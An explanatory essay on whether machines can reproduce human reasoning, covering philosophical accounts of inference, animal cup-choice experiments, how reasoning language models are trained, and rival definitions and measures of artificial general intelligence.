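# Whether machines can reproduce general human reasoning, and what this means for artificial general intelligence

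## What is being asked when people ask whether machines can reason?

Reasoning is moving from information one has to a conclusion that the information supports. Philosophers since Aristotle have often treated it as what sets humans apart from other animals. It has a similar place in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually described as a machine with roughly the breadth and depth of human cognitive ability. People who expect such a machine soon and people who think it impossible often disagree about whether a computer can reason at all or can only produce a good imitation. The disagreement also matters for safety, because some arguments that AGI would be dangerous assume that it would reason well about how to reach its goals.

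The question "Can machines reason?" can mean several things, depending on what counts as reasoning and whether "machines" refers to any possible machine, those that someone could afford to build, or those that run today.

### What reasoning is

For example, an experimenter working behind a screen hides food in one of two cups, then lifts the first cup and it is empty. So the food is in the second cup.

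Someone who watched the food go into the second cup would know by perception that it was there, and someone who found it there a minute ago would know by memory. Here neither source is available. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, a study of children too young to talk, describes logical reasoning as a complementary way to learn facts that perception and memory cannot supply alone.

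Learned association is easier to mistake for reasoning. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, traces the usual distinction to the psychologist David Premack: association links two events an animal has perceived, whereas inference links a perceived event to one the animal can only imagine. An animal that has found food under the unlifted cup fifty times may choose it again out of habit. Habits build gradually, so psychologists treat success on the first trial as a sign of inference.

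Calculation is harder to separate from reasoning. In the textbook chapter *Deductive Reasoning*, Evans counts the predictions that climate scientists calculate from their mathematical models as deductions. A pocket calculator also follows valid steps, but it doesn't help decide which calculation is relevant to the question. Someone with £20 who wants three tickets at £6 each can use a calculator to get 18. Choosing that calculation and concluding from the result that £20 is enough is reasoning. The boundary is blurred, and much of the argument about machines concerns cases near it.

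Someone can reach a true conclusion, and have good evidence for it, without reasoning from that evidence. In a case Melis adapts from the philosopher Errol Lord, a football fan learns that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams played each other that day, so the evidence supports her conclusion. But she dislikes Real Madrid so much that she would have concluded the same from almost anything, which means her belief does not depend on the evidence.

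Philosophers disagree about how much this dependence involves. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. If "taking" means holding a further belief, that these premises support this conclusion, then that belief works as an extra premise. The thinker now needs another belief, that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll anticipated this regress in 1895. Smithies drops the requirement altogether in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. Melis keeps a weaker version, in which the reasoner has a feeling that the step is a good one and is disposed to give up the conclusion if a premise fails. Neither view requires the reasoner to think about evidence as such.

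The disposition matters most for machines, because an observer can test it from outside by changing the premises and checking whether the conclusion changes too. A common stricter definition, given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that reasoning is a private mental act of weighing reasons. If "mental" is read as "conscious", the question of whether machines can reason becomes the question of whether they can be conscious. It seems better to keep the two questions separate, and to count a move to a conclusion as reasoning if the move depends on the support for that conclusion, even if the reasoner can't reflect on it.

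### Deduction, induction and abduction

Inferences differ in how strongly their premises support their conclusions. In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. In Evans's example, someone plans to catch either the 8.00 train or the 8.10 bus. You learn that they did not catch the train, and you deduce that they took the bus. If they had in fact called in sick, one of the premises was false, but the deduction was still valid. The inference about the two cups has the same form, "A or B; not A; therefore B", which logicians call the disjunctive syllogism.

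Induction draws on observed cases, as when a commuter whose train has been late most mornings this month concludes that it usually runs late. Induction can also go from a known frequency to a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Louise, a Flemish college student. Since 96 per cent of such students speak both Dutch and French, Louise presumably does too, though she may belong to the other 4 per cent.

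Abduction is inference to the best explanation. You come into the kitchen in the morning and find a plate, breadcrumbs, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton, and you conclude that a housemate got up for a midnight snack. A burglar might have left them, but that explanation is more contrived. If you then notice that someone has forced the back door, a burglar looks more likely. New information can overturn an abduction or an induction, but adding premises can't make a valid deduction invalid. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out another weakness of abduction, which is that the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be the best of a bad lot.

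Philosophers and psychologists tend to agree that people use abduction constantly, including when they trust what others tell them, do science or diagnose illness. A machine that could only deduce would therefore reproduce a small part of human reasoning.

### Why a right answer leaves the process open

The two cups come from a real experiment. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* credits the task to Grether and Maslow, with later changes by the psychologist Josep Call, who gave it to great apes. An animal that reasons by exclusion will choose the second cup, but so will an animal that does something much simpler.

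An animal may just avoid the cup it has seen to be empty, with no expectation about the other. Martin-Ordas (2024), in *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees*, calls this the avoidance hypothesis and also describes a strategy called "maybe A, maybe B". An animal using that strategy treats each cup as a place where food might be but does not connect the two, so seeing that one is empty does not make it certain that the other has food. Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, describe another possibility, from the psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey. The animal imagines the food in one cup, treats that guess as fact, and guesses again if the cup is empty.

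With two cups, all of these processes lead to the same choice, so experimenters add cups to tell them apart. In one version, a third cup never goes behind the screen. In another, the experimenter hides one piece of food in each of two pairs of cups, then shows that one of the four cups is empty. Its partner must then contain food, while each cup in the other pair has an even chance.

| Process | Two cups | Third cup in plain view | Two pairs of cups |
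|---|---|---|---|
| Inference by exclusion | The other cup | The other cup from behind the screen | The partner of the empty cup |
| Avoiding the empty cup | The other cup | Either remaining cup | Any of the three remaining cups |
| "Maybe A, maybe B" | The other cup | The other cup from behind the screen | Any of the three remaining cups |
| One guess, revised if wrong | The other cup | The other cup from behind the screen | The partner about half the time |

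Animals have had mixed results on the harder versions. The same method applies to machines, where a correct choice is evidence of reasoning only when the simpler processes would have led to a different one.

Failure must be interpreted with the same care. Melis points out that a subject may deduce correctly in an easy task and get lost in a harder one, as most adults do with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. Nobody concludes from this that they cannot reason about two cups. Hesitation doesn't show that someone isn't deducing either, since a mathematician can follow a long proof step by step and still be unsure of the result.

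### Human reasoning goes wrong too

People frequently do not reason logically, and the best-known evidence of this is a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Yet those who compare machines with people often assume that people follow the rules of logic.

Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule to check is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over?

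The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule allows a consonant behind it. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, report that only five of the first 128 students to face the problem got it right, while 46% chose A and 4 and another 33% chose A alone. Even after turning over the 7 and finding an A, some students maintained that they had not needed to turn it.

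The subject matter of the rule makes a large difference. In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) pooled 228 experiments and compared the four standard patterns of choice. The correct pattern made up 19% of these choices when the rule was abstract, 29% when it concerned everyday matters such as journeys and means of transport, and 64% when participants had to look for people who might be breaking a rule, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. The last version is also a somewhat different task, because participants look for rule-breakers rather than find out whether a rule is true.

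It is less clear why people go wrong. Wason thought they were trying to confirm the rule. Evans found evidence against this by adding a "not" to the second half of the rule. Most people still chose the cards mentioned in the rule, which were now the correct ones. He calls this matching bias. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue that the usual answer is not a mistake. *From is to ought, and back* explains that they read the "if" sentence as a statement about probability, whereas the standard analysis reads it as a strict logical claim about four cards. But that defence does not cover every error. In experiments that Evans describes, 71% of participants accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, and only 10% accepted one of the same form with an unbelievable conclusion.

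We still say that people reason despite all this, so it would be inconsistent to treat a machine's logical slips, or its sensitivity to the wording of a problem, as proof that it does not reason. These errors count against it only if they show that its conclusions do not depend on the support for them.

### Language models, reasoning models and chains of thought

Most of the current argument concerns large language models. Such a model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). During training, a program goes through a huge collection of text and adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually comes next more probable. To generate text, the computer picks a probable token, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text.

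A network trained only in this way continues text, which does not always answer a question, so developers train it further. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on this later stage, Verma (2026) distinguishes three methods. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate worked examples. Preference tuning uses a learned judge, usually a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program that checks the output, for example by running code or comparing an answer with the known one.

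Most of the training that distinguishes reasoning models relies on the checking program. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, count OpenAI's o1 as the first such model. During this training, a model makes many attempts at a problem, the program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the kind of text found in successful attempts more probable. Human examples of reasoning can help but are not essential. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with no worked examples at this stage, rewarding only correct answers and the required layout. The model learned to solve problems, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek trained the full R1 model by alternating imitation and reward, partly to fix these problems.

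The text that such a model generates before its answer is its chain of thought. For the two cups, it might read, "The food is in one of the cups. The first cup is empty, so the food must be in the second." Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the model can use the intermediate results it has written down in later steps. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that networks of the usual design can solve a strictly larger class of problems with a chain of thought than without one.

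This training needs answers that a program can check, which favours mathematics and code. *SARL* (2026) calls this dependence a bottleneck in fields where the right answer is ambiguous. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that when the program checks only the final answer, training reinforces any chain that ends correctly. A chain with two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound derivation. Like an experimenter with only two cups, the trainer sees a correct result but cannot tell what led to it. Reading the chain may help, but researchers dispute whether it shows the process that produced the answer.

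### Four questions in one

With these distinctions in place, "Can machines reason?" separates into at least four questions:

1. Could any machine reason, given unlimited time and memory?
2. Could anyone build one with the resources that people will really have?
3. Does one exist now?
4. Does it reason in the way humans do?

People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. The question of principle is whether reasoning is computable, meaning that a Turing machine (an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules on an unlimited tape) could carry it out. Even if it is, the practical question remains open. Perfect chess is computable, since a program could in theory follow every line of play to its end, but no computer has the time. Problems like this, whose computing demands grow too fast, are called intractable. Kempt and Lavie report that the cognitive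 scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that human cognition may be a form of computation but argue that recreating it computationally is intractable. This argument concerns resources, so anyone who cites it to show that machines cannot reason in principle has misread it.

A single machine that reasons would settle both the question of principle and the practical one, at least for the problems it can handle.

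The remark that a language model "only predicts the next word" causes a different confusion. It describes how the model learned and how it produces text, and it is a fair reason to suspect that the model works differently from a person. But it shows that the model does not reason only if no process of that kind could amount to reasoning. Kempt and Lavie reject that premise. They grant that reasoning models lack common sense and grounding in the world, and are brittle as a result, but they hold that imitating the way people think out loud, then testing and revising the result, is itself a form of reasoning. They would rather ask whether this reasoning is "human-level" than whether it is "human-like".

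Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, whose view Kempt and Lavie discuss, take the opposite side. They argue that computation relates inputs to outputs, while people approach the world with theories about what causes what. This dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "reasoning" means. If reasoning requires only that conclusions depend on their support, then well-chosen tests, the equivalent of extra cups, can eventually settle the question. If it also requires a human kind of causal understanding, a machine could pass every such test and critics could still deny that it reasons.

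None of the four questions is about breadth. A machine might reason well about algebra and nothing else, and the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence" is meant to exclude such a machine.

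## What would count as artificial general intelligence?

People disagree about how broad a machine's abilities must be to count as AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted.

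### Where the term came from

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 and suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones unknown to them when they were created. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) dates the term to 2002 and also credits Peter Voss. It explains that "artificial intelligence" originally meant machines that think as people do, but that the field had drifted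 towards programs for one problem at a time.

Gubrud compared machines with people, while Goertzel's book put more weight on learning. Most later definitions develop one of these two ideas.

A system's generality is separate from its level of performance. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. It also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

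### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition meant to avoid any mention of people. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

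To get a single score, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's expected reward in every environment, giving more weight to the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward given what has happened so far.
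- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

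An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that count most.

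Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. They rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. They are unsure how well people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

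Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can work out K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to K. But those bits go into an exponent, so a 20-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice of machine as "highly nontrivial", and Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, reports that any software agent is optimal under some choice of machine. This is a serious weakness in a measure that was meant to be absolute.

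### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that high scores on tasks are poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using general abilities, but a chess program need not have any. Developers can produce skill without such abilities by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying huge amounts of practice. For example, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to win.

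Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills across a range of tasks. Suppose two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither they nor their developers knew about beforehand. The one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. His formal definition also accounts for how much the final test differs from the practice. To compare machines fairly with people, he would use only tasks that require no language or other learned knowledge, just what humans seem to know from birth about objects, agents, small numbers and space.

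Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about whether a giant look-up table could be intelligent. Suppose the table already contained a good response to every situation in a vast number of environments. Legg and Hutter accept that it would be highly intelligent, however absurd its size, because it would succeed. They think it odd to judge intelligence by the resources used. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. On Chollet's view, the intelligence belongs to whoever filled in the table. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a middle position, accepting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubting that it is all there is to it.

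### Paid work and human percentiles

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is closer to Gubrud's idea, and a company, or a government worried about jobs, has an obvious reason to care about it. Under this definition, it doesn't matter how the system does the work or how long it took to learn. The value of work also depends on the economy, so the same machine could qualify in one decade and not in another.

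OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly considered a purely financial test, which would count a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

The "Levels of AGI" framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid that classifies systems as narrow or general and by level of performance. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an "Emerging" system matches an unskilled human, and the next three levels, "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso", correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, was a Virtuoso narrow system,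 while the chatbots of 2023 counted as Emerging AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" without qualification to mean the Competent level, or roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks.

With this grid, people can agree about a system's abilities without first agreeing on whether to call it an AGI. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the grid because it treats generality as all or nothing, when a system might cover a few, most or all domains. They also propose five levels of generality.

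### Tests designed for people

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they turn to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests go together. It describes a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 points to be an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, both since superseded:

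| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total can be misleading, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile. A system with 90 points and no ability to store memories, they note, would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to adding the scores, because in people one extreme deficit usually impairs overall functioning. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores together before taking a root, so GPT-5's zero for storage would make its overall score zero.

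Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. An intelligence test works on a person partly because the person has not prepared for those particular puzzles. Chollet recalls a 1960s program that solved the geometric analogies found in such tests. Its programmer had worked out the method, so the program's score was weak evidence of general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid this problem by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and by recommending that examiners reword questions to catch systems that have trained on the test. This helps, but it leaves a lot to the examiner's judgement.

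### An artificial scientist

Bennett instead holds that an AGI should adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. In his account, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. He counts learning from little data and using little energy as part of adaptability. A scientist also has to choose which questions to pursue, plan experiments and carry them out, find out what causes what, and decide when to stop exploring and use what they have learned. So Bennett's AGI needs motives and the ability to act, which a system could lack and still get full marks by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard.

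Bennett criticises Legg and Hutter, as well as Chollet, for treating intelligence as a property of software. Whether a program succeeds depends on the hardware that runs it, the body it controls and the world that body is in, so he wants to assess the whole system. This makes the definition harder to apply, since researchers usually want to compare models before anyone has put them into a particular machine.

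### One system under three definitions

Suppose a company trains a system on a million examples from each existing occupation. Given a complete file on a job, the system works without supervision and, with robots for the physical parts, outperforms people at most paid work. But it retains nothing from one job to the next, and when a new occupation appears, the company has to collect another million examples and train it again.

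OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet this definition even if it remembered nothing from one job to the next.

Under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that gets full marks in nine domains but none for storing long-term memories scores 90 out of 100 and is not an AGI.

Chollet sets no threshold, but he reserves "general" AI for systems about as general as people. A person might learn the new occupation in a few months, from far fewer than a million examples. The system acquired its skill through an enormous amount of practice, so it falls well short of human generality.

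Conversely, a newly built machine that could learn everything faster than any child, but had not yet learned anything, would do very well by Chollet's definition, even though it would have no general knowledge and could not do a job.

### Is anything general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denies that general intelligence exists, in people or machines. He accepts that human-level AI is possible, but he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and that we overlook this because we can't imagine the tasks we are unable to understand. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes his example of the nerve fibres that run from the eyes to the brain, about a million from each eye. If a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random but fixed order, all the information would still arrive, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.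 The visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

Yampolskiy goes further and defines a general agent as one that can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans are not general in this sense, because programs can already do things that he says no unaided human can learn to do, such as recovering passwords from the sound of typing and predicting someone's sex from an image of their retina. He accepts that any AGI would already be a superintelligence under this definition, which makes it a poor guide to what most people mean by AGI.

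A mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to support LeCun. It states that no method of learning or searching does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, counted equally. Suppose a light goes on, off, on, off, and you have to predict what it will do next. If every possible sequence is equally likely, the light is as likely to be on next as off, so following the pattern will make you right half the time, no more often than tossing a coin. Learning works only if some sequences are more likely than others, and a method that suits one kind of world will do worse in another.

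The theorem rules out a learner that is good at every possible problem, but nobody needs to solve every possible problem. It leaves open how good a learner could be at the problems that actually come up. Legg and Hutter don't count all environments equally, so the theorem does not apply to their measure. Chollet makes a similar point about our universe, whose physical laws make some tasks far more common than others. A set of algorithms with a rule for choosing between them is itself an algorithm, so an AI could not escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, as Yampolskiy suggests it could.

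Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to make the objection precise. Majumdar argues that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and limits on resources such as computing power and time. In the basic proof, Majumdar takes any system that does better on one task than on another and sets the pass mark between the two results. The system then passes if only the first task ever comes up and fails if only the second does.

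Majumdar also argues that an "arbitrarily small" change in how often tasks come up can remove a system's AGI status, but this overstates what the proof establishes. If the definition lets a system fail on 5 per cent of tasks, the change used in the proof moves more than 5 per cent of the task mix onto tasks the system fails. A system that fails on only 1 per cent would keep its status under any shift of less than four percentage points. A large enough change can still remove the status, so a system that does well on today's mix of tasks may do badly on next year's.

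### Human breadth as a yardstick

Chollet agrees with much of this. He notes that people cope well with puzzles in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved largely for life on the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but even a fit person could not survive on Venus. Calling someone fit makes sense as long as everyone knows which activities are meant.

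He concludes that researchers should measure AI against the range of things people do, since no other range means much to us. This answers most of LeCun's objection. If "general" means "about as broad as human ability", then AGI is what LeCun calls human-level AI, and the remaining disagreement is about the name.

Majumdar also objects that people differ too much in ability, education and access to tools for "human-level" to mean anything definite. To deal with this in practice, Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to an AI system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would then report what percentage of the sample the system beats in each of ten mental faculties. This supplies most of what Majumdar asks for, including the tasks, the scoring and some of the limits on resources. The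 percentages would depend on the sample, as they do for any human norm, but people still use such norms, including in medicine.

The human level has no special status. Goertzel told Musser that it is "an arbitrary point", and a machine might pass it in some faculties years before others. It is a useful benchmark mainly because institutions and jobs are designed around people with roughly that mix of abilities.

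### How much of each definition is about reasoning

| Definition | Reasoning | Knowledge, perception, memory and action |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Has no separate score, but finding simple patterns brings most of the reward | Count whenever they bring reward |
| Chollet | Central, especially induction from a few examples | Basic innate knowledge is assumed, and learned knowledge should not help |
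| OpenAI | Matters as far as paid work needs it | Matter in the same way, and the system must act autonomously |
| Levels of AGI | One cognitive ability among many, with no fixed share | Most cognitive tasks count |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 points out of 100, or 20 with mathematics | Memory 30, perception 20, knowledge and literacy 20, speed 10, physical action 0 |
| Bennett | Central, especially working out causes | The system must also act, experiment and have motives |

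Hendrycks and colleagues give reasoning 10 points, with 4 for induction and 2 for deduction. The other 4 are for working out what other people believe, planning, and inferring an unstated rule from feedback. Abduction has no points of its own. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the definition also leaves out six of the theory's sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and control of movement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition leaves out autonomous action and does not state whether a system may wait for a prompt.

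A machine could reason as well as any person and still not be an AGI if it could not form lasting memories or recognise what it saw. The reverse is also possible, because Burnell and colleagues include reasoning among their ten faculties but deliberately assess what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it works. A machine could earn full marks for reasoning even if its conclusions did not depend on the support for them, unless the examiners varied the problems enough to reveal this.

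## Do other animals reason?

Psychologists who study animals, like people who test machines, can see what a subject chooses but not how it chose. Philosophers argued about whether animals reason for more than two thousand years before anyone ran a controlled experiment, and their disagreements still affect what experimenters look for.

### From Aristotle to Darwin

Aristotle held that all animals perceive and that many also remember and imagine, but that only humans reason. Later writers summed up his view by calling humans "the rational animal". Huber (2026), in *Popperian Dogs*, calls this view a prejudice that has mostly survived, though philosophers have often disputed it.

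*Do chimpanzees reason logically?* (Engelmann, Haux and colleagues, 2023) retells an ancient test case from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. A dog chasing a rabbit reaches a point where the path splits into three. It sniffs the first path and then the second, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that the rabbit took one of the three paths and, since it did not take the first two, must have taken the third. Chrysippus eventually decided that the dog was doing something simpler.

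In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed two tests for telling humans from machines, then used the same tests to tell humans from animals. He thought that nobody could distinguish a well-made mechanical monkey from a real one, but that the tests would identify a mechanical human. First, it might produce words, and even cry out when someone touched it, but it could not put words together to answer whatever people said to it. Second, it might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, because a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every situation.

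Descartes thought that animals fail both tests. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot hold a conversation. Many animals are better than we are at one thing and hopeless at others. He took this as a sign that they work like machines, since a clock also keeps time better than a person can. This test of breadth is very demanding, because people are bad at some kinds of problem too, and nobody concludes from this that they lack reason.

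David Hume took the opposite view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), which has a chapter on the reason of animals. A dog that hears anger in its master's voice expects a beating, much as a person expects a flame to burn. Hume thought that both expectations come from habit, formed by repeatedly experiencing the two things together, rather than from working through an argument. On this view, animals easily qualify as reasoning, because much of what Hume calls reasoning is what psychologists now call association and contrast with reasoning.

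Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". His theory gave people a reason to expect this, because if humans and apes descend from a common ancestor, human reasoning probably developed from abilities that apes share. But we can't infer from common descent how much apes can do, since our ancestors could have acquired a great deal after the two lines separated.

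### Two cups

Great apes, several kinds of monkey, dogs, pigs, goats and grey parrots have passed the two-cup test of inference by exclusion, according to *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring*. When Engelmann and colleagues gave the test to 16 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, the chimpanzees chose the right cup in 95% of trials.

To check whether apes were just avoiding the empty cup, Josep Call added a third cup that never went behind the screen. When he removed the empty cup, the apes preferred the remaining cup from behind the screen to the one that had stayed in view. When he removed the cup with the food instead, that preference weakened.

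In another version, devised by David and Ann Premack, the animal watches someone put two different foods, say an apple and a banana, into separate containers. It then sees the person eating the apple and has to infer which container is now empty. Some chimpanzees and grey parrots pass. *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* (Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues, 2018) describes a control in which the experimenter only took one of the foods out of a pocket and put it back. The parrots then chose at random, so seeing a food was not enough to make them avoid its container.

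Using sound makes the inference longer. If an experimenter shakes one container and nothing rattles, the animal has to work out that this one is empty and that the food is therefore in the other. Schloegl, Schmidt and colleagues tested six parrots this way in *Grey parrots use inferential reasoning based on acoustic cues alone* (2012). The birds did better than chance, and nearly all of them chose correctly the first time, so they had not learned the answer during the experiment. Over the whole experiment, however, they did better than chance only when the experimenter shook the container from side to side, and not when she shook it up and down, a movement that resembles a parrot bobbing its head.

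Schloegl and colleagues also gave the birds a choice between a container that the experimenter shook silently and one that she rotated silently. The birds had no preference, which suggests that they had not just been avoiding a silent, shaken container. But when the researchers repeated the original test, the group's choices after a silent shake no longer differed reliably from chance, largely because one of the six birds had reversed its preference.

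None of this rules out the "maybe A, maybe B" strategy, in which an animal does not connect the two cups. Two older experiments that Pepperberg and colleagues describe make this strategy look plausible. In 2001 Watson and colleagues ran something close to Chrysippus's test. A person carried a toy behind three barriers in turn and came out empty-handed, though the toy was not behind any of them. After searching behind two barriers, five-year-old children hurried to the third, while dogs slowed down, as if giving up.

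In the same year, Call and Malinda Carpenter hid a treat in one of three tubes that apes could look into before choosing. After finding two tubes empty, apes chose the third without looking into it just 13.9% of the time. They chose without looking further almost as often (12.5%) after finding only one tube empty, when they could not yet know where the treat was.

### Three and four cups

Tests with more cups can show whether an animal connects the hiding places. In the three-cup task, the experimenter hides one piece of food in a lone cup and another in one of a pair of cups. The lone cup certainly contains food, while each cup in the pair has a 50% chance of containing food.

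In the four-cup task, an experimenter hides one piece of food in each of two pairs of cups. In one version, the experimenter then shows that one cup is empty, so the other cup in that pair must contain food. In the other version, the experimenter takes food out of one cup, so the other cup in that pair must be empty and the animal should choose from the other pair.

Engelmann and colleagues gave the three-cup task to 14 chimpanzees and both forms of the four-cup task to 13 of them. The chimpanzees' results appear below with those of children in earlier studies. Where there are two figures, they come from different studies.

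| | Three cups: chose the certain cup | Four cups, one shown empty: chose its partner | Four cups, food taken from one: chose the other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected from deduction* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *Expected from a random choice of remaining cup* | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| *Expected from guesses treated as facts* | 50% | 50% | Close to 100% |
| Chimpanzees | 51% | 48% | 85% |
| Three-year-olds | 60% | 58%, 76% | 60% |
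| Five-year-olds | – | 76%, 82% | 98% |

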